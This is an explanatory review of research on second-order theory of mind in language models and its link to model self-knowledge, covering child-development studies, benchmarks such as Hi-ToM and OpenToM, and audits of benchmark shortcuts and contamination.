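# Second-order theory of mind in language models and its relation to self-knowledge

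## What are second-order theory of mind and self-knowledge, and why might they be linked?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to an agent and to use them to predict or explain what that agent does. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to Premack and Woodruff, who in 1978 defined it as an ability to impute mental states to oneself as well as to others. Psychologists have since studied how people read other minds far more than how they read their own. They built tests for young children, and researchers now give versions of those tests to large language models.

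Second-order theory of mind is the ability to work out what one party believes about another party's beliefs. Self-knowledge, for a language model, is accurate information about its own knowledge, dispositions or internal states. The two may be linked because people who talk to a model form beliefs about what it believes, and a model trying to work out those beliefs would seem to need both abilities. A model's "beliefs" here are the information its answers depend on, and the tests do not require the word to mean anything more.

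### From a belief to a belief about a belief

The standard test of theory of mind in children is based on a story that Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. A boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while he is away. Children are asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. A child who says where the chocolate really is gets the answer wrong, because Maxi's belief no longer matches reality. Psychologists call any test with this mismatch a false-belief task. The question about Maxi is a first-order belief question because it concerns what an agent believes about the world.

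In 1985, Perner and Wimmer used a story about an ice-cream van to study second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* and *Theory of Mind, Personal Epistemology, and Science Learning* both retell the story, and the latter names the characters John and Mary.

| Event | The van is at the | John thinks it is at the | Mary thinks it is at the | John thinks Mary thinks it is at the |
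|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary see the van | park | park | park | park |
| The van drives off | church | park | park | park |
| John hears about the move | church | church | park | park |
| Mary hears about it too, and John does not know that she has | church | church | church | park |

The experimenter then asks where John thinks Mary will go to buy her ice cream. The correct answer is the park. John is right about what Mary believes until she separately hears the news, so a child has to update Mary's belief without changing John's belief about it. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, the experimenters asked this second-order belief question only to children who had already passed a memory question and a question about reality, which guards against mistaking losing track of the story for a failure of reasoning.

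Children pass first-order tasks at around four and second-order tasks about two years later, according to *Knowing minds* (Kloo, Sodian and colleagues, 2021), which followed a group of German children from the age of two and a half. Second-order performance improves gradually. In one test, a boy has already found the hidden puppy, but his mother wrongly thinks he expects a toy for his birthday. On two questions about this story, the children averaged 0.65 points out of 2 at exactly five years and 1.27 at five years and nine months.

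A wrong answer to such a question is hard to interpret. A child who says "church" may be reporting where the van is, or may have correctly worked out where Mary will go but reasoned no further. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* makes this point with a similar story about hidden chocolate and attributes five-year-olds' errors to their choice of a first-order strategy.

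Correct answers can also be misleading, especially when they come from a language model. The correct answer here, the park, is also the first place the story mentions, so a rule such as "name the first location" earns full marks. A rule that produces correct answers without the reasoning a test is meant to measure is called a shortcut. Psychologists have also retold the van story in print for four decades, so a model may have seen it, or a close copy, in its training data. Researchers call this problem contamination.

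Writers count layers of belief differently, and some include the person answering the question. Researchers testing language models usually count only the beliefs in the question, so asking what John thinks Mary believes involves two layers.

### Where the model stands in the question

A model that answers the van question is reasoning about John and Mary as a reader of their story. The question requires second-order reasoning, but none of the beliefs in the story are about the model. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model can reason this way about a situation it is part of.

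Suppose instead that a user, Dana, thinks her language-model assistant cannot open her calendar. Her belief is about the model, but it is still first-order because its content is an ordinary fact about the world. Inferring it takes no more nesting than inferring that Dana thinks her printer is broken.

Dana can also have a belief about what the assistant believes. Suppose she told the assistant that a meeting was on Tuesday. She later hears that it has moved to Thursday, and meanwhile a calendar tool gives the assistant the new date without her knowing. Dana now has a second-order belief about the model: *Dana believes [the assistant believes [the meeting is on Tuesday]]*. This has the same structure as the van story, with Dana in John's place and the assistant in Mary's.

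Published work often uses "theory of mind" both for tracking beliefs in a story and for understanding what a user believes about the assistant, and for some time the available tests could not have distinguished the two. Ma and colleagues' 2023 table of 21 benchmarks includes four that cover beliefs of the second order or higher, and all four give the model text to read. The same review found only three benchmarks that treat the tested model as an active participant that perceives a situation, communicates and acts, and none of those three covers second-order beliefs. Evidence that a model has one of these abilities is at most indirect evidence that it has the other.

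### What counts as self-knowledge

The term "self-knowledge" covers measures that have little in common. One is calibration, which concerns whether a model knows that it knows something. Researchers ask the model for answers and its confidence in each, then compare that confidence with how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a large batch of answers with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent of them should be right.

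Self-prediction is a model's forecast of its own behaviour, scored against what it then does. A researcher might describe a dilemma, ask the model which option it would choose, and then present the dilemma in a fresh conversation. In cross-prediction, a different model forecasts the first model's behaviour. If self-prediction is more accurate even though both models had the same evidence about the first model's behaviour, the first model seems to have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

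Detecting an internal state is another kind of self-knowledge. In the best-known test, experimenters add a pattern that represents some concept to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), then ask the model whether anything has interfered with it.

A model can do well on one measure of self-knowledge and badly on another. For example, it could be well calibrated because it lowers its confidence when a question's wording looks obscure, without examining its own internal state. This would not help it predict which option it will pick in a dilemma. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) treats these measures separately and counts a report as introspection only if it relies on privileged access and comes from a representation *about* the model's own processing. The paper gives the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever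 the size of an internal signal passes a threshold. Such a rule could detect tampering reliably without monitoring anything as its own mental state.

Singh and colleagues write that philosophers disagree about what self-knowledge is. Some hold that a system inspects its own states, perhaps with a dedicated monitor, while others hold that it infers them, much as it infers the states of others. They criticize claims of inner inspection, and regard inferential self-knowledge as an easier standard to meet.

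### How a model could fill in its own belief

In the van story the innermost term is Mary's belief, but in a belief about what the model believes, it is the model's own state. This is the only reason to expect second-order theory of mind and self-knowledge to go together, and it is weaker than it first looks. John's belief about Mary depends on what John has seen and heard, not on what Mary actually believes. Likewise, what Dana thinks the assistant believes depends on Dana's evidence, so the assistant can sometimes say what she thinks without knowing its own state. It does need to know its own state to tell whether she is right, or to anticipate what she would conclude from behaviour it has not yet shown.

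Even where the term is needed, a model could supply it in more than one way.

A model could treat itself as one more character. This works in the calendar example because everything relevant is in the record of the conversation: what Dana said, what the tool returned, and what she could and could not see. The assistant can track "the assistant" the same way it tracks Mary. A model that works this way should predict its own behaviour about as well as it predicts anyone else's from the same record. An equally skilled model should predict that behaviour just as well, so self-prediction would match cross-prediction. Across a range of models, those that are good at reading stories would also tend to be good at predicting themselves, because both tasks would use the same skill.

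A model could also recall general facts about how people see AI systems and how such systems behave. For instance, many users think that chatbots are eager to agree, and a model can repeat this about itself without using any information specific to itself. Predictions based on general facts are right as long as the model is typical, but they should fail where it is unusual. The clearest test is to retrain a model so that it acquires an odd habit. A model that relies on general facts would keep predicting the ordinary behaviour. This route doesn't require skill with nested beliefs, so it gives no reason for second-order scores and self-prediction to rise together, except that larger models tend to be better at most things.

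The remaining possibility is that the model draws on its own state. Suppose Dana thinks the assistant considers a certain chess opening unsound, but they have never discussed it. The assistant can infer little about its view of the opening from general facts about chatbots. A model that could consult its own evaluation would know whether Dana was right. It should also predict itself better than an equally informed outsider can, and its predictions should shift when retraining changes its behaviour, even if nobody describes the change to it. Singh and colleagues point out that a model might do this by simulating its own processing, in effect starting to compute the answer it would give. That would count as privileged access, though not as introspection in their strong sense.

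These predictions do not fit the intuition that started the inquiry. The character route, which involves no special self-knowledge, gives the best reason to expect a correlation between ordinary second-order scores and self-prediction. Access to its own state would not help a model with John and Mary, so a model with that access might predict itself very well and still fail the van story. A correlation between the two scores would therefore not by itself be evidence of privileged access, nor would the lack of one be evidence against it. A model could also use more than one route, relying on the conversation when it settles the matter and on something else when it does not.

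### What the human evidence suggests

Psychologists and philosophers have argued over similar alternatives for people. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich (2004) describe the Theory Theory, a widely held view that people detect their own mental states using the same body of psychological knowledge they apply to others. They reject it in favour of a separate monitoring mechanism, whose job they think is almost trivial. The mechanism copies a representation *p* from a person's store of beliefs, embeds the copy in the form "I believe that *p*", and puts the result back in the store. If the Theory Theory is right, children should master tasks about themselves and matching tasks about others at about the same age. The monitoring account is compatible with this but gives no reason to expect it. It predicts that children detect their own current states early.

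Nichols and Stich limit their monitor to detecting mental states. They class the use of knowledge about those states to predict behaviour as reasoning, and they hold that people reason about themselves with the same theory of mind they use on everyone else. They cite an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter in which people who had taken a placebo, and who expected it to cause palpitations, tolerated stronger electric shocks than others did. Most of them denied that the supposed drug had made any difference. They had the wrong theory of what was driving their behaviour, rather than a wrong reading of what they currently felt. If this division is right, both camps should expect self-prediction to depend partly on mindreading (attributing mental states), though they disagree about the detection of internal states. A model that predicts its own behaviour by partly running its own computation would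 not fit either account neatly.

The classic evidence for parallel development comes from Gopnik and Astington (1988). They showed children a familiar sweet box and asked what was in it. They then opened it to reveal something else and asked what the children had thought was inside before it was opened. Most four- and five-year-olds remembered their mistake, but three-year-olds often named the real contents. In *How we know our minds* (1993), Gopnik concluded that many three-year-olds misreport their own immediately past states much as they misreport other people's, and that both improve at about four, when children come to understand that minds represent the world and can get it wrong. Gopnik and Meltzoff later tabulated the ages for other states, and found that children handled pretence before three and desire between three and four, both for themselves and for others.

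However, the sweet-box question has to be about a former belief, because nobody can report a belief as false while still holding it. The task therefore combines memory with self-attribution, and it provides little evidence of whether a child can detect what she thinks now. Nichols and Stich argue that their monitoring account explains such results about as well as the Theory Theory does, and in some cases better.

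Work on children's awareness of their own ignorance avoids the problem of memory for past beliefs. Rohwer, Kloo and Perner, in *Escape From Metaignorance* (2012), tested 92 children aged roughly three to seven. In one condition the experimenter hid a toy in a box without first showing the child any toys, then asked whether the child knew which toy was inside. Even the youngest group correctly said they did not know 97 per cent of the time. In another condition the child first saw two toys, and the experimenter then hid one of them behind a screen. The child still could not know which it was, but correct answers fell to 22 per cent in the youngest group, 31 per cent among four-year-olds and 35 per cent among five-year-olds, then rose to 93 per cent at six. When asked whether they really knew or were just guessing, only 5 of the 45 children under six who had claimed to know took the claim back.

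A second experiment narrowed down the cause. If young children were weighing the odds of being wrong, they should be less likely to claim they know which toy is hidden when there are more possibilities. Rohwer and colleagues showed 101 children two, three, five or ten toys before hiding one, and the number of toys made no significant difference. They conclude that young children go by a feeling of competence and think they know the answer when a plausible one comes easily to mind. This bears on language models because they can produce a plausible answer to almost anything.

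Children also begin to pass second-order tasks at about six, and Kloo and colleagues think the two abilities are linked. In their account, a child who has seen both toys can admit ignorance only if she considers two possibilities for what is in the box and recognizes that either could be true. This requires her to reason about her own perspective, much as the van story requires her to reason about John's view of Mary's perspective. When they tested 67 children, second-order scores at age five predicted awareness of ignorance nine months later. The correlation was 0.35, or 0.29 after they controlled for verbal ability and inhibition (the ability to suppress a tempting response).

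In the same data, however, the correlation was only 0.09 when the researchers measured both abilities at five years and nine months. If the two tasks draw on the same capacity, the correlation should be at least as strong on the same day as across nine months. Kloo and colleagues suggest that the test may have been less sensitive the second time. Noise is a plausible explanation because the second-order test had only two questions, and children's scores on it at the two ages correlated at just 0.21. A measure this unreliable can hide a real relationship or produce a spurious one. Even a correlation of 0.35 would account for only about 12 per cent of the variation between children.

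Another longitudinal study, by Lecce and others, suggests a direction for the link. Among 83 children, understanding of other people's false beliefs at about four and a half predicted what the children later knew about their own memory, but early knowledge about memory did not predict later theory of mind. This fits the idea that children learn to read others and then apply the skill to themselves. Brain imaging gives less clear support for a common source. Filevich and others scanned 24 children aged five and six and linked success on the hidden-toy task to a prefrontal region that did not overlap with the prefrontal areas typically associated with theory of mind in adults. Kloo and colleagues review both studies.

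For older participants, the most direct evidence comes from *Linking metacognition and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2021). Metacognition is knowledge or monitoring of one's own thinking. The study compared explicit tasks, in which people report on their own knowledge, with implicit ones, in which the experimenter infers their uncertainty from behaviour. Autistic children and adolescents, who tend to find mindreading harder, were less accurate than their peers on the explicit task but not on the implicit one. In a second experiment, adults without autism became less accurate about their own performance when they had to do a mindreading task at the same time. In both experiments, mindreading ability was associated with accuracy only on the explicit task. *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues,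 2019) had earlier found the same pattern in autism.

An extra task can hurt performance just by adding mental load, so the argument for a shared resource depends more on the contrast between explicit and implicit measures than on the interference alone. The contrast also limits what carries over to language models. Calibration from stated confidence resembles the explicit tasks, but self-prediction has no counterpart in these experiments. They measured memory for past beliefs, awareness of ignorance and accuracy of confidence. None compared people's predictions of their own behavior with those of a well-informed stranger.

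Researchers who accept a link disagree about its form. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, compares four accounts and defends the simplest, on which people know their own attitudes only by applying their mindreading ability to themselves. Williams, Lind and Happé (2009), in *Metacognition may be more impaired than mindreading in autism*, agree with him that mindreading and self-knowledge are not independent and that self-knowledge does not come first. But they think the evidence from autism favours a single mechanism with two modes of access, one for other minds and one for one's own.

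## How well do language models answer second-order questions?

Early tests of theory of mind in language models mostly covered first-order beliefs. The review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of a set of false-belief tasks in a study by Kosinski, about the same as six-year-old children. Second-order questions were rarer, and the tests that include them differ so widely in format that a model that guesses will get half the answers right on one test and fewer than 7 per cent on another.

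### Comparisons with children, and a harder benchmark

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison with people, tested 11 models and children aged seven to ten on the same tasks. The tasks covered false beliefs and non-literal language, and included a second-order version of the Sally-Anne test, which is similar to the Maxi story. The researchers rewrote the standard tests to see whether the models could cope with new wording, and they scored both open and closed questions.

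The 11 models included base models, which have only learned to predict text, and models further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT family did best and often outscored the children, while no base model reached the children's level. Van Duijn and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning helps because it rewards a model for communicating cooperatively and taking the other speaker and the context into account.

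That result combines all the tasks. According to Keller and Eisenmann's (2026) summary in *Understanding Large Language Models*, large models such as GPT-4 passed the original version of the second-order story, but the models did not always pass when the researchers reworded or altered it. Most children pass second-order tasks by about age six, so much of the models' lead over older children may come from the other tasks.

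Wu and colleagues' *HI-TOM* (2023) introduced a harder benchmark, Hi-ToM, which extends the Sally-Anne story to several characters, objects and locations. The characters miss some events and tell each other things, publicly or privately, that may be lies. Each story has five questions, ranging from a zeroth-order question about where an object really is to a fourth-order question about four nested beliefs. A model chooses from 15 options, so random guessing would score about 6.7 per cent.

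*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that accuracy on Hi-ToM falls systematically as the order rises, and that the lies make the higher-order questions especially hard. Wu and colleagues took their own results as a reason to doubt that language models had genuine theory of mind. But their doubts were greatest about higher-order questions, which they define as those with three or more nested beliefs, so their conclusion applies less strongly to second-order questions than it may seem to.

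### Comparisons with adults

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) compared five models with adults. They wrote seven new stories of about 200 words each, on subjects such as marital infidelity and workplace competition, so that the stories could not have been in any model's training data. Each story had ten true-or-false statements about the characters' mental states and ten about facts. The factual statements checked comprehension.

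The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "true" and "false" as its next word, so the models could not write out any reasoning first. They tested the Google models in February 2023 and the OpenAI models in December 2023 and January 2024.

Street and colleagues count the person answering as one of the orders, so the statements they call third-order are second-order in this report. The table uses this report's numbering and shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

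| | First-order | Second-order | All mental-state statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| PaLM (Google) | 64 | 55 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 54 | 52 | 52 |
| Flan-PaLM (Google) | 100 | 95 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 100 | 95 | 89 |
| Adults | 96 | 93 | 90 |

GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM matched the adults on second-order statements, and the other three models did barely better than guessing. LaMDA answered "true" every time. PaLM has the same size and initial training as Flan-PaLM but lacks its instruction tuning, so the gap between them fits van Duijn and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models did better than base models on tests also given to children.

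The second-order scores are based on only 14 statements. The researchers presented each in four ways, and GPT-4 got 53 of the 56 answers right, compared with 52 (93 per cent) for the adults. Each adult answer was the majority's choice among about 50 people on average, drawn from 29,259 people in the United Kingdom who each judged a single statement. A majority tends to be right more often than its individual members, so a typical adult working alone would probably score lower than 93 per cent, which makes the models' results somewhat more impressive than they look in the table.

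The abstract of Street and colleagues' paper instead emphasizes that GPT-4 scored 93 per cent on what they call sixth-order statements, against 82 per cent for adults. Their analysis found that this difference was not statistically significant, but that the adults' lead at the fifth order, 98 per cent to 82, was. The term "sixth-order" also overstates how deeply the mental states are nested. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published levels count every mental-state verb, including verbs that stand side by side in joined clauses. Counting only nested states and leaving out the person answering, it finds three or four layers at both of the top two levels.

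GPT-4's scores do not fall steadily with depth. It scored only 73 per cent at third order, then recovered at fourth and fifth order. Street and colleagues looked for something unusual in the third-order statements and found nothing, but each level has so few statements that a handful of difficult ones could produce such a dip.

Street, Siy and colleagues have become more cautious about what their results mean. In their 2024 preprint, they concluded that the best models "have developed a generalised capacity for ToM". They dropped that claim from the abstract of the 2026 version, where they suggest that the linguistic abilities of large models may support more complex inferences about minds. In the discussion, they add that success with true-or-false statements may not carry over to dialogue or to interactions among several agents.

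### Recent results

You et al. have since tested four much newer models on Hi-ToM. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, all four scored far above chance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 80.3 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 79.8, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 70.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 62.5.

These figures combine all five orders, and two fifths of the questions are zeroth- or first-order. If both GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got all of those right and each order counts equally, their averages on the remaining three orders would be about 67 and 38 per cent, respectively. Their second-order scores could be well above those averages if accuracy falls with depth, but the combined figures do not show whether they are. On HOPTOM, a benchmark that You and colleagues designed to block shortcuts, the same four models average 62 per cent on second-order questions when they write out their reasoning.

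Mistakes in Hi-ToM's answer key make its scores even harder to interpret. The benchmark contains each question twice, with different instructions to the model. You and colleagues found that for 35 of the 120 second-order questions, the two copies have different answers marked as correct. A model that gives the same answer to both copies of such a question will have at least one marked wrong. There are no human scores for comparison, because You and colleagues tested their human participants on HOPTOM rather than Hi-ToM.

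*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write out the beliefs in a story instead of choosing an answer. It used 895 short stories from ToMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark on which GPT-4 had scored about ten points below people. A model had to list the facts of each story and then each character's relevant beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. The score combines the share of the model's list that matches a reference list with the share of the reference list that the model recovered, so a model loses marks for both missing and invented beliefs.

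The table compares these scores with accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions for six of the models.

| | Multiple-choice questions | Listing facts | Listing first-order beliefs | Listing second-order and deeper beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 80.7 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 77.3 | 80.8 | 51.5 | 46.5 |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 73.5 | 78.8 | 42.0 | 41.3 |
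| Llama-3.3 70B | 71.3 | 57.4 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.8 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 31.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 54.0 | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 |

The last column is almost purely a second-order score, because third-order beliefs make up less than 5 per cent of its reference beliefs. Most models score much lower on characters' beliefs than on facts. But six of the nine models that did this task scored higher on second-order and deeper beliefs than on first-order ones. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is tracking which facts each character knows, shares or can infer.

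The models' ranking is more reliable than their absolute scores. The researchers checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's work against human annotations of 21 stories, then had it write the reference lists. GPT-5 decided which beliefs matched. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Llama-3.3 70B, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the order of the models barely changed. GPT-5 agreed with human judgments 88 per cent of the time, and Llama 76 per cent.

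In a second task, the researchers gave models the beliefs and asked them to classify each one, partly by how many layers it had. Gemini-2.5 Pro correctly labelled 96 per cent of the second-order beliefs, GPT-5 90 per cent, and the small Qwen3 8B only 50 per cent. High scores on this task show that a model can parse nested sentences, which is only part of answering a second-order question. A model can recognise that "Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the box" has two layers without being able to work out from the story that Bob believes it.

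Listing beliefs and answering questions turned out to be different skills. Gemma-3 27B came second of nine at listing beliefs but last on the multiple-choice questions. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases in which a model answered every question about a story correctly but attributed knowledge of an event to a character who was absent when it happened.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

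These tests all measure whether a model can tell what someone believes. In practice, a model more often has to use that information, for example to predict what a person will do or to choose its own next step.

*SimpleToM* (2024) tests both abilities with short everyday stories in which people have different information. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The explicit question would be whether she knows that the milk is sour, and the applied questions would be whether she is likely to pay for it and whether it was reasonable of her to do so. The applied questions should be easy for anyone who has answered the explicit one, but the paper reports a "jarring gap" between explicit and applied theory of mind in the leading models of the time. Performance also varied greatly between types of scenario.

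In *Position* (2024), Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a player uses literal theory of mind to predict rock and functional theory of mind to choose paper.

Riemer and colleagues had language models play simple games of this general kind against very simple partners, with a table setting the payoff for each combination of moves. Some models were good at stating what their partner would do (literal performance) but quite poor at responding to the partner (functional performance). The reverse also happened. Riemer and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks are broken because they measure only the literal ability, when the functional one usually matters more.

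The shopper example involves only one layer of belief, and an opponent who always plays rock does not need to model anyone else's mind. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about second-order questions. Models that struggle to act on simple beliefs probably also struggle to act on nested ones, but this has to be tested separately. Hi-ToM cannot be used to test this because, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* points out, it does not pair questions about recognizing a belief with questions about applying it.

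However, a model that fails to act on a belief may still have represented it correctly. Street and colleagues note that performance can differ from underlying competence in people too. Autistic people, for example, often pass structured theory-of-mind tests when asked directly but find it hard to apply the same reasoning spontaneously.

Some evidence for this reply comes from models' mistakes. Ullman altered a standard false-belief story so that the misleadingly labelled bag was transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to infer that the character would know what was inside. Pi and others examined errors of this type, and Keller and Eisenmann report that many came from gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world rather than from a failure to represent beliefs. Many of the errors disappeared once the story stated that the character could see through the bag.

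In one experiment by You et al., a model only had to record who witnessed each event and who knew that they had witnessed it. An ordinary computer program then used these records to answer the nested questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on Hi-ToM rose from 62.5 to 87.6 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 70.6 to 87.6, while the two stronger models gained only about two points each. DeepSeek and Gemini could evidently extract much of the information they needed but did not use it well. However, the researchers had told the models exactly what to record, and a model might not assemble this information when answering unaided.

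The reply would be weak if people could use it to excuse any failure. It is most convincing in cases like the transparent bag, where supplying one missing step corrects the mistake.

By 2023, the best models could judge second-order statements about short stories as accurately as most adults, without writing out any reasoning. Models remain less reliable when a story has many characters, movements and lies, or when they have to list the characters' beliefs instead of judging statements about them. They could have reached these scores by working out who believes what, by taking shortcuts, or by doing both.

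## Do the scores survive controls for shortcuts and contamination?

A high score on second-order questions is good evidence of second-order reasoning only if the model couldn't have achieved it by easier means. The model might have used a shortcut, or the test items might have been in its training data. These problems need different controls, because a story written after training cannot have been in that data but may still allow a shortcut.

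### Counting the events behind a question

According to You and colleagues, how often the word "thinks" appears in a question is a poor guide to the reasoning the question requires. They instead count the separate story events that a solver has to find.

1. Amy and Ben watch someone put a cake in the fridge.
2. Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the cupboard.
3. Ben peeks in and sees the cake in the cupboard, but Amy does not notice him.

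The answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is the fridge, because event 1 is the last event Amy knows Ben saw. Her own belief about where the cake is comes from event 2, the last thing she saw happen to it.

To state this generally, let *q* be the list of people whose beliefs the question names, starting with the outermost, and let *k* be the length of the list. Let *x* be the fact they have beliefs about, such as the cake's location. For each *j* from 1 to *k*, take the first *j* names and find the latest event that settles what that shorter chain of people believes about *x*. Call the number of that event *s*ⱼ. The effective order of the question is the number of different events found:

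*r*(*q*, *x*) = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*

In the cake story, *s*₁ is 2 and *s*₂ is 1, so the effective order is two. A question has full effective order when *r* equals *k*, meaning every layer of belief depends on a different event.

Full effective order does not guarantee that the right answer differs from an easier one. The table compares three versions of the story.

| Version | Effective order | Correct answer | Where the cake is | Where Ben thinks it is |
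|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben stays and watches Amy move the cake | 1 | cupboard | cupboard | cupboard |
| Ben leaves and never peeks | 2 | fridge | cupboard | fridge |
| Ben leaves, then peeks unseen | 2 | fridge | cupboard | cupboard |

If Ben stays, a solver can answer correctly by reporting where the cake is. If he leaves and doesn't peek, that fails, but a solver can still ignore Amy and report where Ben thinks the cake is. If he leaves and peeks, both shortcuts fail. The ice-cream van story also rules out both, because Mary hears about the move without John knowing.

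Even with the peek, a model can answer correctly by naming the first place mentioned, as in the van story. This shortcut would fail if the cake started on a table.

### What audits of existing tests found

You et al. calculated the effective order of questions in three benchmarks, Hi-ToM, ToMi (2019) and ExploreToM (2025). Computer programs generated the stories in all three, so the calculation could use a log of every event. ToMi contains short stories like the Sally-Anne test, and ExploreToM uses a program to search for stories that are difficult for models. The table covers only second-order questions.

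| Benchmark | Questions audited | Mean effective order | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 1.40 | 40.0% |

In all the other questions, a single event determines both layers. The most common reason in ToMi and ExploreToM is that one character leaves but nothing happens to the object while they are away. For example, Ben might go out while Amy washes up, and the cake stays where they both last saw it. This accounts for 2,881 of the 3,080 ExploreToM questions without full effective order. In most of the remaining cases, both characters saw the same final move.

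Hi-ToM does best in the table, but for two thirds of its second-order questions, the right answer matches the outer character's own belief or the object's real location. That count leaves out questions a solver could answer by ignoring the outer character, so the share answerable by some shortcut may be higher.

The audit does not show that any model took a shortcut. A model that notices Amy and Ben were both watching, and concludes that one event determines both layers of belief, is reasoning properly. But a model that never distinguishes Amy from Ben would do equally well on these questions, so we cannot tell from a high score which kind of model produced it.

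The same problem affects the closest match between models and adults. GPT-4 judged Street and colleagues' second-order statements as accurately as adults did, but You and colleagues put the mean effective order of those statements at 1.07, which means that only one of the 14 depended on two separate events. These stories have no event logs, so You and colleagues had a language model identify the events, and it may have mislabelled a few. The comparison is fair because the adults judged the same statements, but the task was easier than the term "second-order" suggests. People also take shortcuts. Wilson and others (2023) found that adults' scores on some deeply nested questions fell sharply once they could no longer answer correctly by following only part of the chain.

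Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, searched eight benchmarks for shortcuts. They showed a language model a small sample of questions and answers from each benchmark and asked it to suggest simple rules that might predict the answers. They then turned each rule into a short program and ran it on other questions from the same benchmark. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it scored at least 20 points higher than both random guessing and always giving the most common answer. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the right option. They found shortcuts in Hi-ToM, ToMi, ExploreToM and FANToM, a benchmark made of conversations.

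For Hi-ToM, giving the object's location at the moment the outermost character leaves got 95 per cent of the answers right. For ExploreToM, naming the last container mentioned in the story, whatever the characters believed, correctly answered 72 per cent of the questions about containers. The finding about ToMi matters less here because its two main rules cover questions about where an object really is and where it was at the beginning, so they do not show that its second-order belief questions have a shortcut.

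The two audits are hard to reconcile on Hi-ToM. Zhong et al. report that their rule answers 99 per cent of third- and fourth-order questions correctly. You et al. separately examined stories in which the characters tell each other nothing. In about one in ten of the fourth-order questions about these stories, the right answer differed from what the outermost character believed, so the rule should fail on those questions. The benchmark's faulty answer key may explain the conflict. You et al. worked out the answers from the events, while a program scored against the published key would also get credit for matching the key's mistakes.

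Whichever figure is more accurate, the models in You and colleagues' tests were not following this rule consistently. They scored between 62 and 80 per cent on Hi-ToM after writing out their reasoning, well below what the rule achieves. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also scored lower than the shortcuts that Zhong and colleagues found. A benchmark can therefore have a shortcut that models do not use. This weakens the case that shortcuts explain the models' scores, though the models could still be using shortcuts that nobody has found.

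### What models learn when a shortcut is available

The risk is greater when developers train models on these benchmarks, because training rewards any method that produces the right answer. Zhong and colleagues trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on ExploreToM. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 62 per cent on ExploreToM to between 94 and 96 per cent, depending on the training method. On Hi-ToM, which has similar questions but was not used in the training, its score fell from 44 per cent to about 35.

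In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a model trained on shortcut-prone data was asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks some beans are. It answered based only on what Jack had seen and left Nathan and Emma out of its reasoning. This is the same mistake as ignoring Amy in the cake story.

They then trained the same models on benchmarks in which they had found no shortcuts. One was OpenToM, which has longer stories about characters with preferences and intentions. They compared supervised training, which shows the model the correct answers, with reinforcement training, which has the model write out its reasoning and rewards it if the final answer is right. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OpenToM.

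| | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, after training on first-order questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50.7 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| Supervised training | 95.0 | 77.3 | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement training with written reasoning | 95.0 | 87.7 | 74.3 |

Both methods produced the same first-order score, so the advantage of reinforcement training came from second-order questions. Written reasoning explains part of that advantage, since reinforcement training without it reached only 79 per cent at second order. The models in the last column had never practised on second-order questions, so they seem to have applied something they learned on first-order ones.

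Zhong and colleagues also changed a word or two in each story so that the correct answer changed, for instance by replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, the model with supervised training dropped from 83 to 66 per cent, while the one with reinforcement training dropped from 89 to 81. The smaller drop suggests the second model relied more on the details that determine the answer.

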